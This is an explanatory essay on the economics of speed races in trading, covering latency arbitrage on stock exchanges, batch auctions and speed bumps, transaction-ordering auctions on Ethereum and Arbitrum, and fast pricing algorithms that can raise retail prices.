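Most exchanges run on limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. A limit order stays on the exchange's list until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Under continuous trading, the exchange handles orders and cancellations one at a time, as they arrive. Traders called market makers keep offers to buy and to sell on the list and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread.

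In an invented example, one share of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index is worth $100.00. A market maker offers to buy a share at $99.99 and to sell one at $100.01. A race then goes as follows:

1. A futures contract on the same index jumps in Chicago, so the fund's share is now worth $100.10.
2. The offer to sell at $100.01 is out of date. Traders call it a stale quote.
3. Programs at several firms notice the jump at almost the same moment. The market maker's program sends a cancellation, and the others send orders to buy at $100.01.
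4. The exchange handles whichever message arrives first. If that is an order to buy, the sender gets a share for nine cents less than it is worth, and the exchange tells everyone else that they were too late.

Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. It can happen between venues trading the same share as well as between a future and a fund. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* that in the US the same shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can start a race on all the others.

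### Why public news is worth racing for

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why a trader can profit from news even when everyone learns it at the same time. An exchange that handles messages one by one has to put somebody first, and whoever is first can trade at the old price before the quote is updated.

A simplified version of their model shows who pays for this. Suppose that each hour, 90 ordinary investors each buy or sell one share of the fund, and the fund's value jumps up or down by 10 cents ten times. Ten equally fast firms compete, one as market maker and the other nine as snipers.

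With the quotes one cent from the true value, the market maker earns 90 cents an hour from investors. After each jump, all ten firms send a message, and each message is equally likely to arrive first. The market maker is too late nine times out of ten, and each time it loses 9 cents. These losses cost it an average of 81 cents an hour, leaving it with 9 cents. Each sniper wins an average of one race an hour and also earns 9 cents.

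No firm wants to change roles, so the one-cent distance is an equilibrium. If the quotes were closer to the true value, sniping would pay better than making the market. If they were further away, the snipers would start offering better prices themselves. In general, let *i* be the number of investors and *j* the number of jumps per hour, *J* the size of a jump and *h* the distance between each quote and the true value. The two roles pay the same when:

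*ih* = *j*(*J* − *h*)

The left side of the formula is what investors pay, and the right side is the total prize for sniping. Both are 90 cents an hour in the example. The formula includes neither the firms' reaction time nor the number of firms.

Suppose one sniper buys equipment that makes it a microsecond faster than the rest. It wins all ten races and earns 90 cents an hour instead of 9, so the others have to buy the same equipment or leave. Once all ten have it, each earns 9 cents again, minus the cost of the equipment. If the equipment costs 9 cents an hour, nobody makes a profit. If it costs 30 cents, only three firms can cover their costs. Either way, the firms spend all 90 cents they collect from investors, which is complete rent dissipation. When the next generation of equipment comes out, they have to upgrade again to compete for the same 90 cents.

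The model also works if a slower firm makes the market. The firm loses every race, which costs it 90 cents an hour, and collects 90 cents an hour from investors, so it breaks even. Aquilina and colleagues added this case because much of the sniping they found was at the expense of slower traders.

### Shorter gaps, same profit

Budish and colleagues tested the idea on an S&P 500 futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move almost together over minutes or hours, but often not over a few milliseconds, which lets a program buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

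The median gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit from a gap stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, usually less than a hundredth of one percent of the index. Gaps did not become rarer, and their number mostly rose and fell with market volatility. Budish and colleagues estimate that this one trade yields about $75 million a year in total profit.

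Traders' reactions became about fourteen times faster, but the profit from reacting first did not shrink. In the market-entry experiment, cutting reaction times that much would have removed most of the gain from moving first, but a sniper that arrives first keeps its nine cents no matter how soon its rivals follow.

### Counting the losers

These races were hard to measure because exchanges' public records leave out orders that have no effect. If five programs try to buy at a stale quote and one succeeds, the record shows that trade but not the four failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues obtained fuller data through a legal request from the UK's financial regulator to the London Stock Exchange. The exchange handed over every message to and from traders about shares in 350 large companies during nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. These included the replies telling traders that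 they had been too late.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been responding to the first. The limit was the time the exchange took to process and report the first message plus the fastest reaction they had observed, 29 microseconds. It averaged about 200 microseconds. By this definition, the whole race takes place within the reaction lag, so the traders are all responding to the same news and not to each other.

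The most common gap between the winner of a race and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. About 4% of the time, the loser had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

| | 100 largest companies | Next 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Proportion of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
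| Average prize per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |
| Fall in trading costs if races ended | 19% | 11% |

For one of the 100 largest companies, the races added up to 0.043 seconds a day, and more than a fifth of the day's trading took place in that time. Hundreds of times a day, two relevant messages came within 200 microseconds of each other on the same side of the market. If the messages had arrived at random, this would have happened about 1.4 times a day.

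Snipers won about 90% of the races, and traders cancelling their orders won the rest. Winners sometimes misjudged the news, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money a second later.

Market makers are the first to lose money from races. Outside races, they earned an average of about 0.24 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade after allowing for later price changes. In races, they lost about 1.8 basis points. When somebody took their quotes, the fastest firms did little better than the others, losing 1.7 basis points compared with 1.9, although they tried to cancel much more often, in 35% of cases compared with 8%.

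Market makers recover these losses by setting wider spreads, as in the model. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this adds about £53,400 to the cost of every £1 billion of trading outside the races, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 investment. Ending the races would cut the cost of trading by about 17% across the whole market. They estimate that the total at stake in the races is about £60 million a year for UK shares and $5 billion a year for shares worldwide.

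The worldwide figure is much less certain than the counts. It is based on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London's, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. Budish co-wrote both the theory and the London study. Still, daily race profits in London rose and fell closely with trading volume and with how much prices moved, much as the theory predicts.

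### Why the firms don't hold back

A program that left a stale quote alone would gain nothing, because the next program in the queue would take it and the market maker would never know which one had held back. In the real-time prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond to a defection during the rest of the game, but a race on an exchange has no later stage for a response. Another race starts a minute later over a different quote. A firm that sniped last time has the same chance in it as everyone else, and nobody can withhold a later payoff from that firm.

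The usual explanation also cites the large number of anonymous rivals, though in London the top six firms won 82% of the races and the top three won more than half. The same firms also accounted for most of the lost races, which suggests that they were about equally fast. One might expect six firms that meet tens of thousands of times a day to find some way to spare each other expense.

The firms would want to limit their spending on speed, not the sniping itself, since sniping brings in the money. In the example, ten firms that all stayed slow would each keep 9 cents an hour. But a firm that secretly bought faster equipment could win nearly every race. Its rivals would notice only that they were losing more often, which could at first be bad luck, so the detection lag could be long. They would then need to build faster equipment of their own, and a new chain of microwave towers takes months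 to plan and build. The reaction lag that matters for a truce over equipment is therefore far longer than the programs' reaction time, and faster programs don't shorten it.

Outsiders could also undermine a truce. If six firms agreed to stay slow, a seventh could buy fast equipment and take most of the profit. An explicit agreement might well be illegal too. Aquilina and colleagues' data show who won the races but not whether any firm ever tried to hold back, so this explanation rests more on the rules of the market than on direct evidence.

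### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose changing those rules to remove the prize. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together. It finds a price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer, and everyone trades at that price.

Suppose a market maker has offered 100 shares at $100.01, and halfway through the period the fund's value rises to $100.10. The market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel, which is plenty for a program. But suppose it fails to do so, and three firms each bid for the 100 shares:

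| Bidder | Order of arrival | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | $100.05 |
| B | second | $100.08 |
| C | third | $100.09 |

Under continuous trading, A gets the shares at $100.01. In the auction, C gets them even though it came last, and pays between $100.08 and $100.09, because that is the only price range in which exactly one bidder still wants to buy. C gains at most two cents a share, compared with A's nine. With more bidders or another try, competition should push the price close to $100.10, so the market maker loses almost nothing and no longer needs to charge investors for the risk.

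Being slightly faster still helps, but only if the news comes just before the period ends. If the period lasts 100 milliseconds, a firm with a lead of 100 microseconds can use it one time in a thousand. Even then, it has to outbid any other firm that is just as fast.

Dividing time into steps is not enough by itself, and in the market-entry experiment it made players rush. If the exchange gathered orders for a tenth of a second and then picked one at random to buy at $100.01, the nine cents would still be there, and firms would flood it with orders to improve their odds. The auction works because the bidders have to hand the nine cents to the seller. (Some blockchains also hold auctions, but for the order in which transactions are processed, which doesn't return the money to the owner of the stale quote.)

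### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. Delaying every message equally doesn't change whose arrives first, so a speed bump protects market makers only if something is exempt from the delay.

Suppose a sniper's order reaches the exchange 20 microseconds after the news and the market maker's cancellation takes 200. Normally the sniper wins. If the exchange holds orders to buy for 350 microseconds but doesn't delay cancellations, it handles the sniper's order after 370 microseconds, by which time the market maker has cancelled its quote. But if the market maker needed 400 microseconds, the fastest sniper would still win. A speed bump therefore reduces how often snipers profit but doesn't stop them entirely.

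The London data suggest that extra time to cancel might help less than one would expect. Quote owners tried to cancel within a millisecond of the start of a race in only about 22% of cases. Aquilina and colleagues' best guess is that most owners heard that somebody had taken their quote before they had worked out that it was stale. A delay would give them longer, but some would probably still be too slow. An exchange can avoid this problem by watching other markets itself and changing quotes on their owners' behalf.

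IEX, the US exchange operator that Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* made famous, already uses a speed bump to delay share orders. It now plans an exchange for options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a set price. According to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026), the new exchange will delay orders and will also be able to cancel or reprice quotes on market makers' behalf.

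### The dispute over reform

In 2016, the head of a lobby group for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, a claim the London data make hard to defend for shares. The data fit better with the milder objection that the cost is too small to matter. Aquilina and colleagues accept that households saving for retirement need not worry about half a basis point. But a 17% cut in trading costs would save a large fund that trades constantly a lot of money.

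Electronic trading has also made markets much cheaper to use, and the timing suggests that most of these savings don't depend on the race for speed. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell mainly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. Reforms that curb the race would therefore probably put few of the savings at risk. A batch auction, for example, would still leave the trading to programs but make them compete on price instead of speed.

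Another complaint about speed bumps is that they treat traders unequally. An investor may send an order to buy at a displayed price, only for the quote to be cancelled while the order is waiting. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, sued the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for approving IEX's options exchange. Minsky (2026) reports in *New IEX Options Exchange Is Anticompetitive, 11th Circ. Told* that the company argued the delay mechanism promotes anticompetitive and discriminatory trading. It had also told the SEC that cancelling quotes in this way would hurt investors and benefit only IEX's shareholders and certain market makers.

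The appeals court ruled for the SEC in May 2026. It found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage is a problem in options trading and discourages many market makers from offering quotes. Some of that evidence came from letters by Citadel Securities' smaller rivals, which, like Citadel Securities, had an interest in the outcome. The court decided only that the SEC had acted properly, and it will take trading on the new exchange to show whether the design lowers costs for investors. In October 2026, OCC, a clearing house that settles options trades, announced that it would serve the exchange (OCC, 2026).

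The London Metal Exchange, ICE Futures and Cboe EDGA, among others, have also proposed speed bumps. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on whether or how to address latency arbitrage. Batch auctions have made less progress as a replacement for continuous trading. Some European venues run very short auctions, but alongside a continuous market where traders can still race.

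New exchanges still mostly copy the old design. The Texas Stock Exchange opened with continuous trading in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Live From Dallas*. In November, Options Xchange Group (2026) announced that the SEC had published its applications for two options exchanges. One will rank orders by price and then by arrival time, and the company is advertising it to traders who want low latency. The other will divide trades among orders at the same price according to their size. This gives market makers less reason to race to the front of the queue, but it would not by itself stop a fast program from taking a stale quote.

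Exchanges may have little reason to end the race. In a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Budish argues that modern stock exchanges earn their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. They sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, and both would be worth much less if being a microsecond faster were no longer profitable.

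## Trading bots on blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. To trade on one, a person or program sends out a transaction, which stays pending until somebody adds it to the record in a batch called a block. Transactions take effect in the order they appear in the block. On Ethereum, a network where programs can hold money and run exchanges, miners used to choose this order. Since September 2022, the network has picked a "proposer" at random for each 12-second slot.

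If two bots want the same underpriced token, the one whose transaction comes first gets it, as on a stock exchange. But Ethereum's miners usually put the transactions with the highest fees first, so a slower bot could get ahead by paying more.

### Two bots and a typing error

In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at about ten times its market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could make $267 by buying the tokens elsewhere and selling them to this person in a single transaction. Two bots noticed the opportunity, and *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) records what they did next.

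Pending transactions were public, so each of the two bots could see the other's fee and replace its own transaction with one that paid more. The first bid offered the miner about $1, and they made 85 bids in 14 seconds. The miner used the bids made about five seconds into the contest, so the winner paid $5 and kept about $262. The loser paid about $1.50, because miners also charge for transactions that fail.

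The bots kept bidding for almost nine more seconds, and the winner's last bid was worth about $296, more than the prize. Bidding that much could still reduce the bot's loss. If it had stopped at its previous bid and lost, the failed transaction would have cost it about $66, while winning at $296 would have meant a net loss of only $29.

### Taking turns under threat

Daian and colleagues called these contests priority gas auctions ("gas" measures the computation that a fee pays for). They modelled them as a game in continuous time between two bots, with these rules:

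- A block arrives at a random moment, after 15 seconds on average, and the higher bid at that moment wins.
- Each bot sees the other's bids after a short delay.
- A bot has to pause briefly between its own bids and raise each by at least 12.5%, a limit set by widely used Ethereum software.
- The loser pays part of its last bid.

Because a block may arrive at any moment and end the bidding, each bot has reason to keep a bid in place at all times, and its rival can respond to that bid. If blocks arrived on schedule, both bots would wait until the other had no time to respond and then make a single large bid.

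A bot's best bidding strategy depends on its reaction lag. A bot that sees rival bids quickly can outbid each one by a small amount. But if its lag is longer than the time between a rival's bids, its information is always out of date, and a rival that raises its bid on a fixed schedule without checking other bids can do better.

Both bots would earn more if they bid less. In the cooperative equilibrium that Daian and colleagues found, the bots take turns, each making the smallest allowed raise at set times. If one bids too early or too much, the other immediately bids the full value of the prize, leaving no profit to win.

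This threat works only if the rival can respond quickly. A bot that bids out of turn keeps the top bid until its rival sees it. The chance that a block arrives in that time is about 0.7% with a lag of 0.1 seconds and about 18% with a lag of three seconds. Daian and colleagues calculated that cooperation fails when the lag is three seconds and turns are two seconds apart. It holds when the lag is 0.1 seconds and turns are 0.4 seconds apart, which were their estimates for Ethereum.

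The bots also can't keep raising forever, because after about 17 rounds of minimum raises the fee would use up the prize. If breaking the pattern were profitable at any point before then, the bots would have reason to break it earlier and earlier, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Daian and colleagues found no such point using Ethereum's figures. They proved that neither bot gains by deviating from the plan, but not that a bot would want to carry out its threat. Once a rival has bid out of turn, a modest counterbid might earn more than destroying the prize.

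The bidding data are at best weak evidence of cooperation. Over nine months, the bots' typical raises converged on the 12.5% minimum and on a slightly higher 15%. The winning bot kept a median of 65% of what an opportunity was worth, although this figure includes many opportunities that only one bot pursued. Daian and colleagues read the small raises as movement towards cooperation, though they don't claim that the bots fully cooperated. However, a bot designed to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also make the smallest raise. The bots also reacted faster and made more raises per auction over time, which looks more like competition than cooperation.

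### Bidding in private

In a sealed-bid auction, bots cannot respond to each other's bids. Suppose two bots bid whole numbers for a prize worth 100. If one bids 60, the other can win with 61, and any bid up to 98 can be profitably beaten in the same way. Both therefore bid 99, and each earns 0.5 on average. Daian and colleagues expected Ethereum to move towards sealed-bid auctions once it chose block proposers in advance and produced blocks on schedule.

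It has largely done so. Flashbots, an organisation that builds trading infrastructure for Ethereum, introduced sealed bidding for groups of transactions, as Capponi and Zhu (2025) recount in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*. Under its current system, MEV-Boost, traders privately send their transactions, with an offer of payment, to firms called builders. The builders assemble whole blocks and bid for the right to supply the next one, and the proposer usually takes the highest bid. ("MEV" stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions.)

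Most of the profit now goes to the proposer. *Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling, Saleh and colleagues, 2023) explains that traders compete with each other, as do builders, while the proposer has no competitor during its slot. According to estimates cited in *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (2025), the three largest builders keep average margins of only 1% to 5.4%.

A few traders dominate the market despite private bidding. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) follows 19 traders who exploit price differences between ordinary crypto exchanges and exchanges on Ethereum. They took in $233.8 million over 19 months, before subtracting what they paid for their place in the block. By early 2025, three of them were taking about 90% of the total.

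### Racing with copies

Many traders have moved to cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and send compressed records to Ethereum. On these networks, a single computer called a sequencer usually decides the order of transactions. Arbitrum's sequencer processed them in the order they arrived, so traders again competed on speed. According to *MEV Capture Through Time-Advantaged Arbitrage* (2024), traders keep the profits under this rule and probably spend some of them on faster access.

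Expensive equipment helps less than on a stock exchange because messages reach the sequencer over public networks with random delays. Bots instead send many copies of the same transaction to raise the chance that one arrives early.

Capponi and Zhu's model shows how much they spend on this. Each copy has the same random delay on average, so a bot's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies. If *N* bots compete for a prize *V* and each copy costs *C*, each bot sends this many copies in equilibrium:

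(*N* − 1)*V*/(*N*²*C*)

With five bots, a prize of $1 and a cost of 1 cent per copy, each bot sends 16 copies. Together they spend 80 cents, and each makes an average profit of 4 cents. The number of copies doesn't depend on the average delay, so the bots would send just as many on a network that was ten times faster for everyone.

The fees for failed copies go to the network's operators, so the 80 cents are not all wasted. Building a microwave tower, by contrast, uses up labour and materials. What is wasted is the space that the 79 useless transactions take up and the work of processing them.

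*When Priority Fails* (2025) reports that bots on these networks rarely pay for priority, even where they can. They prefer to send duplicate transactions, probably because blocks come so quickly that a higher fee doesn't reliably buy an earlier place.

### Selling a head start

In April 2025, Arbitrum began selling a time advantage through a system called Timeboost. It holds a sealed auction for each minute of access to an express lane. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The sequencer handles the winner's transactions on arrival and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

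In Capponi and Zhu's model, this head start discourages the losing bots from sending copies that would probably arrive too late. The winner sends more copies than each loser, but the bots send fewer in total. They also bid up the auction price until winning is worth no more than losing, similar to rent equalization in a race to adopt a technology. The network earns less from failed copies, but the auction revenue more than makes up for the loss.

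Capponi and Zhu tested this with data from two months before and two months after the launch. They counted a transaction as a repeat if an identical one came from the same sender within two seconds. Compared with four similar networks, repeats on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, and revenue from failed repeats and auctions rose by about the same amount. Their estimates from a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone imply that repeats fell by 36% to 44% and this revenue rose by at least 80%. Other changes on Arbitrum at the time could have affected the second set of estimates, but both analyses found fewer repeats and more revenue.

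In a longer study, *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Messias and Torres (2025) followed the system until April 2026 and found less encouraging results. Two trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, and a reseller, Kairos, together won 99.74% of the auctions. Of the 48.5 million transactions in the express lane, 30.49% failed. The failure rate for all transactions on Arbitrum fell only slightly, from 13.83% before the launch to 12.61% after.

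These findings are compatible. Duplicate transactions within two seconds are a sign of racing, but a transaction can also fail because the price has moved or an earlier transaction has taken the profit. The auction seems to have reduced duplicates without making most other attempts more likely to succeed.

### When the main bidders stopped competing

Timeboost brought Arbitrum about $7.1 million in its first year, but the price of the express lane collapsed in early 2026. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz et al., 2026) reports that on 12 February, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding against each other and began getting access through Kairos, which buys the lane for a minute and sells its use one transaction at a time.

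| Period in 2026 | Minimum price (ether) | Rounds with a bid | Share won by Kairos | Typical price paid, as a share of the top bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 17,065 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 8,593 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 194 | 23.7% | too few bids |
| From 25 February | 0.001 | 21,837 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

Arbitrum raised the minimum price to protect its revenue, but for a week almost nobody bid, and it lowered the price again. Wintermute and Selini then returned to the auction, mostly with bids close to the minimum. The winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid, which is little if nobody else bids much.

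An outsider briefly showed how much a serious second bid can affect the price. On the night of 17 February, an unidentified bidder began bidding 0.75% below Kairos's usual bid in every round. It won only 13 rounds, but its bids set the price in more than 1,200.

Wintermute and Selini had good conditions for conditional cooperation. They met 1,440 times a day, and Arbitrum publishes past bids, so each could have noticed within minutes if the other had started to bid more. High-speed traders on a stock exchange cannot observe each other's spending on equipment so easily. Still, the two firms competed for ten months, so frequent meetings and visible bids were not enough to produce restraint. This changed when Kairos offered a service designed for their kind of trade.

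Öz and colleagues favour weaker competition as the main explanation for the change, though they find no evidence of an explicit agreement. A more innocent explanation is that paying per transaction leads to better use of the lane, because traders don't have to value a whole minute before it begins, as bidders in the main auction do. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, had already found that bids were only weakly related to the profits that followed. But if better use of the lane were the main reason for the change, total trading profits should have risen, and they stayed about the same.

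The two trading firms and Kairos now keep most of the profit, but outsiders don't know how they divide it because the firms pay Kairos privately. Arbitrum's auction income fell from 12.5% of estimated express-lane profits to 6.7%. These percentages are probably too low because the profit estimates leave out trades that lost money. Messias and Torres's full-year figures imply that Wintermute's auction payments equaled almost half of its arbitrage profits, and Selini's nearly two fifths of its own.

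Öz and colleagues suggest making the winner pay its own bid, or raising the minimum price when markets are volatile and the lane is worth more. They calculate that such a minimum would have recovered at least 80% of the top bids between August 2025 and January 2026. However, the two firms have since changed their behaviour and have already shown that they can do without the lane for a week.

### Has the waste gone or only moved?

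A race won by the highest bid need not, in principle, waste anything. If two bots each bid 99 for a prize of 100, the winner pays 99 to the network or proposer, and nobody builds a tower to send messages faster. In practice, bots still spend resources on timing their bids and looking for opportunities.

Builders on Ethereum compete on speed inside the auction. They do not know exactly when the proposer will choose a block, and a fast connection lets them keep their bids up to date until then, according to *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024). They also produce far more blocks than can be used. In the sample studied in *Becoming Immutable* (2025), one service that passes blocks to proposers received an average of 539 candidates per auction.

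Messias and Torres found that failures on Arbitrum's express lane increased after Kairos became the lane's main buyer, because Kairos submitted transactions from several customers without checking whether they conflicted. In one block, four of the six transactions it submitted failed, but all six succeeded when Messias and Torres replayed them separately. The four that failed had paid Kairos nothing, so its customers had little reason to limit how many they sent.

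Some useless transactions come from bots searching for opportunities, and an auction for speed does little to prevent these. On networks that hide pending transactions, bots can't see opportunities coming, so they keep sending transactions that check prices and trade only if there is a profit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, links this practice to low fees and the lack of a public list of pending transactions. According to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025), such probing accounts for more than half of the computation on a family of networks that includes Optimism and Base.

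The waste has therefore shrunk, though some of it has moved elsewhere. Duplicates on Arbitrum fell, and much of what traders once spent on outrunning each other is now income for someone. But that income depends on bidders continuing to compete, and it can disappear without any gain in efficiency.

### Proposers who gain by waiting

Ethereum's proposers, who collect most of the prize there, play their own timing game. A proposer is supposed to publish its block at the start of its 12-second slot. A committee votes when the block arrives or four seconds into the slot, whichever comes first. The proposer earns more by waiting, because traders keep sending transactions that push up builders' bids.

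Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues analyzed over 150 million builders' bids from March and April 2023 and found that the bids rose by about 0.0065 ether per second. Blocks that proposers signed within the first two seconds got nearly all the votes, but many later blocks got fewer than half, and the share of votes fell towards zero as the four-second deadline approached.

The best delay balances these two effects. Suppose a block is worth 0.063 ether after two seconds, when it is still safe, and 0.0695 after three. Waiting the extra second pays only if the risk of losing the block stays below about 9%. Öz, Kraner and colleagues (2023), in *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate*, also found that waiting could be profitable, but that lost blocks were not always later than those that survived, so a proposer can't be sure how long it is safe to wait.

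In 2023, proposers hardly used this opportunity. They typically signed about 0.8 seconds into the slot, mostly because their signing procedures were slow. *Let Leaders Play Games* (M, Desai and Gujar, 2026) now puts the usual delay in practice at 2.5 to 3 seconds.

Faster networks make these delays worse, because proposers can publish their blocks later and still reach the committee before it votes. A proposer who delays also gains at the next proposer's expense. If everyone publishes two seconds late, each block still contains 12 seconds' worth of transactions and nobody earns more, but the committee has less time to vote. *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) describes a similar prisoner's dilemma on networks where each block can follow as soon as the last is finished. Delays on these networks also reduce the number of blocks, and so the rewards that proposers earn for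 them. The paper proposes paying more for prompt blocks.

The voters could in theory impose an earlier deadline. Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues prove that almost any deadline can be an equilibrium, because voters earn rewards only for agreeing with the majority. For the same reason, a single voter who is stricter than the rest stands to lose rewards. M and colleagues also point out that voters cannot tell a deliberate delay from a slow connection.

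M and colleagues would instead select two proposers for each slot and reward the one whose block reaches voters sooner. In their model, two proposers with equally good connections publish immediately. A much faster proposer would still wait if its rival could barely meet the deadline.

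## Pricing algorithms that answer rivals quickly

Customers pay more when shops stop undercutting each other, just as the Arbitrum network lost auction income when the main bidders for its express lane stopped competing. Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other if each expects a price cut would only bring everyone's price down. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it should get easier as sellers' programs respond faster.

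### What a price cut earns

Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle. Each sells one every ten minutes at a profit of $10, or $1 a minute. If one shop cuts its price by $1 for a week, it gets all the customers and earns $1.80 a minute until the other matches the cut. After that, they share the customers again and each earns 90 cents a minute.

| Rival matches the cut after | Gain before the match | Loss during the rest of the week | Result for the week |
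|---|---|---|---|
| A day | $1,152 | $864 | +$288 |
| An hour | $48 | $1,002 | −$954 |
| A minute | $0.80 | $1,008 | −$1,007 |

A shop that expects its rival to match a price cut within a minute does better to leave its price alone, and the week's 2,016 buyers each pay $1 more than they would after a price cut. As in the real-time prisoner's dilemma, a seller loses very little by not undercutting its rival when both can respond quickly.

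Quick responses also make it cheaper to try raising prices. If both shops earn $9 a kettle and one raises its price by $1, it sells nothing until its rival follows. The wait costs it $1,296 if the rival takes a day and 90 cents if the rival takes a minute.

Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Amazon discouraged price cuts. Amazon's program allegedly matched rivals' price changes immediately and to the penny, but never undercut them. The lawsuit contends that other retailers' programs learned from this that cutting prices reduced their margins without increasing sales.

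### Airlines that proposed fares before selling them

In the airline case that Friedman and Oprea mention, the airlines could propose a price increase without losing any sales at all. They jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which collected their fare changes at least once every weekday and sent them out to all the airlines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) alleges that eight airlines used this database to negotiate fares. A typical increase went as follows:

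1. One airline filed higher fares with a "first ticket date" two weeks away. Until then, it kept selling tickets at the old fares.
2. The others filed the same increase, or a different one, or added other routes.
3. The airlines kept postponing the date until every significant competitor had filed the same fares.
4. The new fares went on sale, and only then did the airlines withdraw the old ones.

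Airlines could also bargain over discounts. If airline A offered a discount on a route that mattered to airline B, B could offer a similar discount on one of A's profitable routes, with a "last ticket date" a few days away. B was signaling that it would drop its discount if A did the same.

As in the four-player laboratory game, punishment was easy to misread. A fare cut meant to punish a rival could look like an ordinary price cut and set off more cuts. The Justice Department argued that the airlines solved this problem with codes in fare footnotes that showed which cuts on different routes were connected.

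A reaction time of about a day is long compared with those of today's pricing programs. The database seems to have helped at least as much by letting airlines communicate as by speeding up their responses.

United and USAir settled in 1992 without admitting anything, and the other six airlines settled in 1994, according to MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994). The first settlement banned first ticket dates and most last ticket dates, but the airlines could still see and match each other's current fares. An airline that wanted higher fares now had to start charging them and risk losing passengers until the others matched them.

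Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared routes the case was more likely to affect with routes it was less likely to affect, and found that prices fell in response to the investigation. Air Freight News reports that, at the trial over JetBlue's planned merger with Spirit, the Justice Department argued that airlines were signalling again by posting fare changes and quickly cancelling them.

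### Fast and slow online retailers

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which. The retailers differed greatly in how often they could change their prices.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Price of the same product compared with A |
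|---|---|---|
| A | at any hour | |
| B | at any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | once a day, in the early morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. When D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual over the next 72 hours, and B did so 34% more often. They took two or three days to respond, even though both could change a price within an hour.

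The slower a retailer was, the more it charged. Shipping costs don't seem to be a main cause of the price differences, according to estimates Brown and MacKay made by comparing packages that differed only in the number of tablets. But D's and E's customers may be less inclined to shop around, which would let those retailers charge more regardless of their speed.

### Higher prices without collusion

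Brown and MacKay's model shows how a difference in speed can raise prices even if no seller ever punishes another. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − *p* + *q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. Its most profitable price is then (1 + *q*)/2. If both choose prices at the same time and can't respond to each other, both charge 1 and earn 1.

Now suppose one seller sets its price on Sunday, and the other has a program that always charges the most profitable price in response. The slow seller knows that if it charges *p*, the program will charge (1 + *p*)/2. The slow seller's profit is therefore *p*(3 − *p*)/2, which is highest when *p* is 1.5, and the program responds with 1.25.

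| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can respond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast seller responds after half the week's sales | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Fast seller responds at once | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.56 |

The slow seller stops competing hard on price because the fast seller's pricing program would undercut it anyway. Both sellers earn more, and the fast one gains more. Neither makes threats or takes account of past prices, so a court would not normally recognise their behaviour as collusion.

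In this version of the model, prices rise because one seller is faster. If the slow seller becomes just as fast, both prices fall back to 1. When both respond after half the week's sales have been made, either would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slow again. High-speed traders, by contrast, have to match each other's equipment or lose every race.

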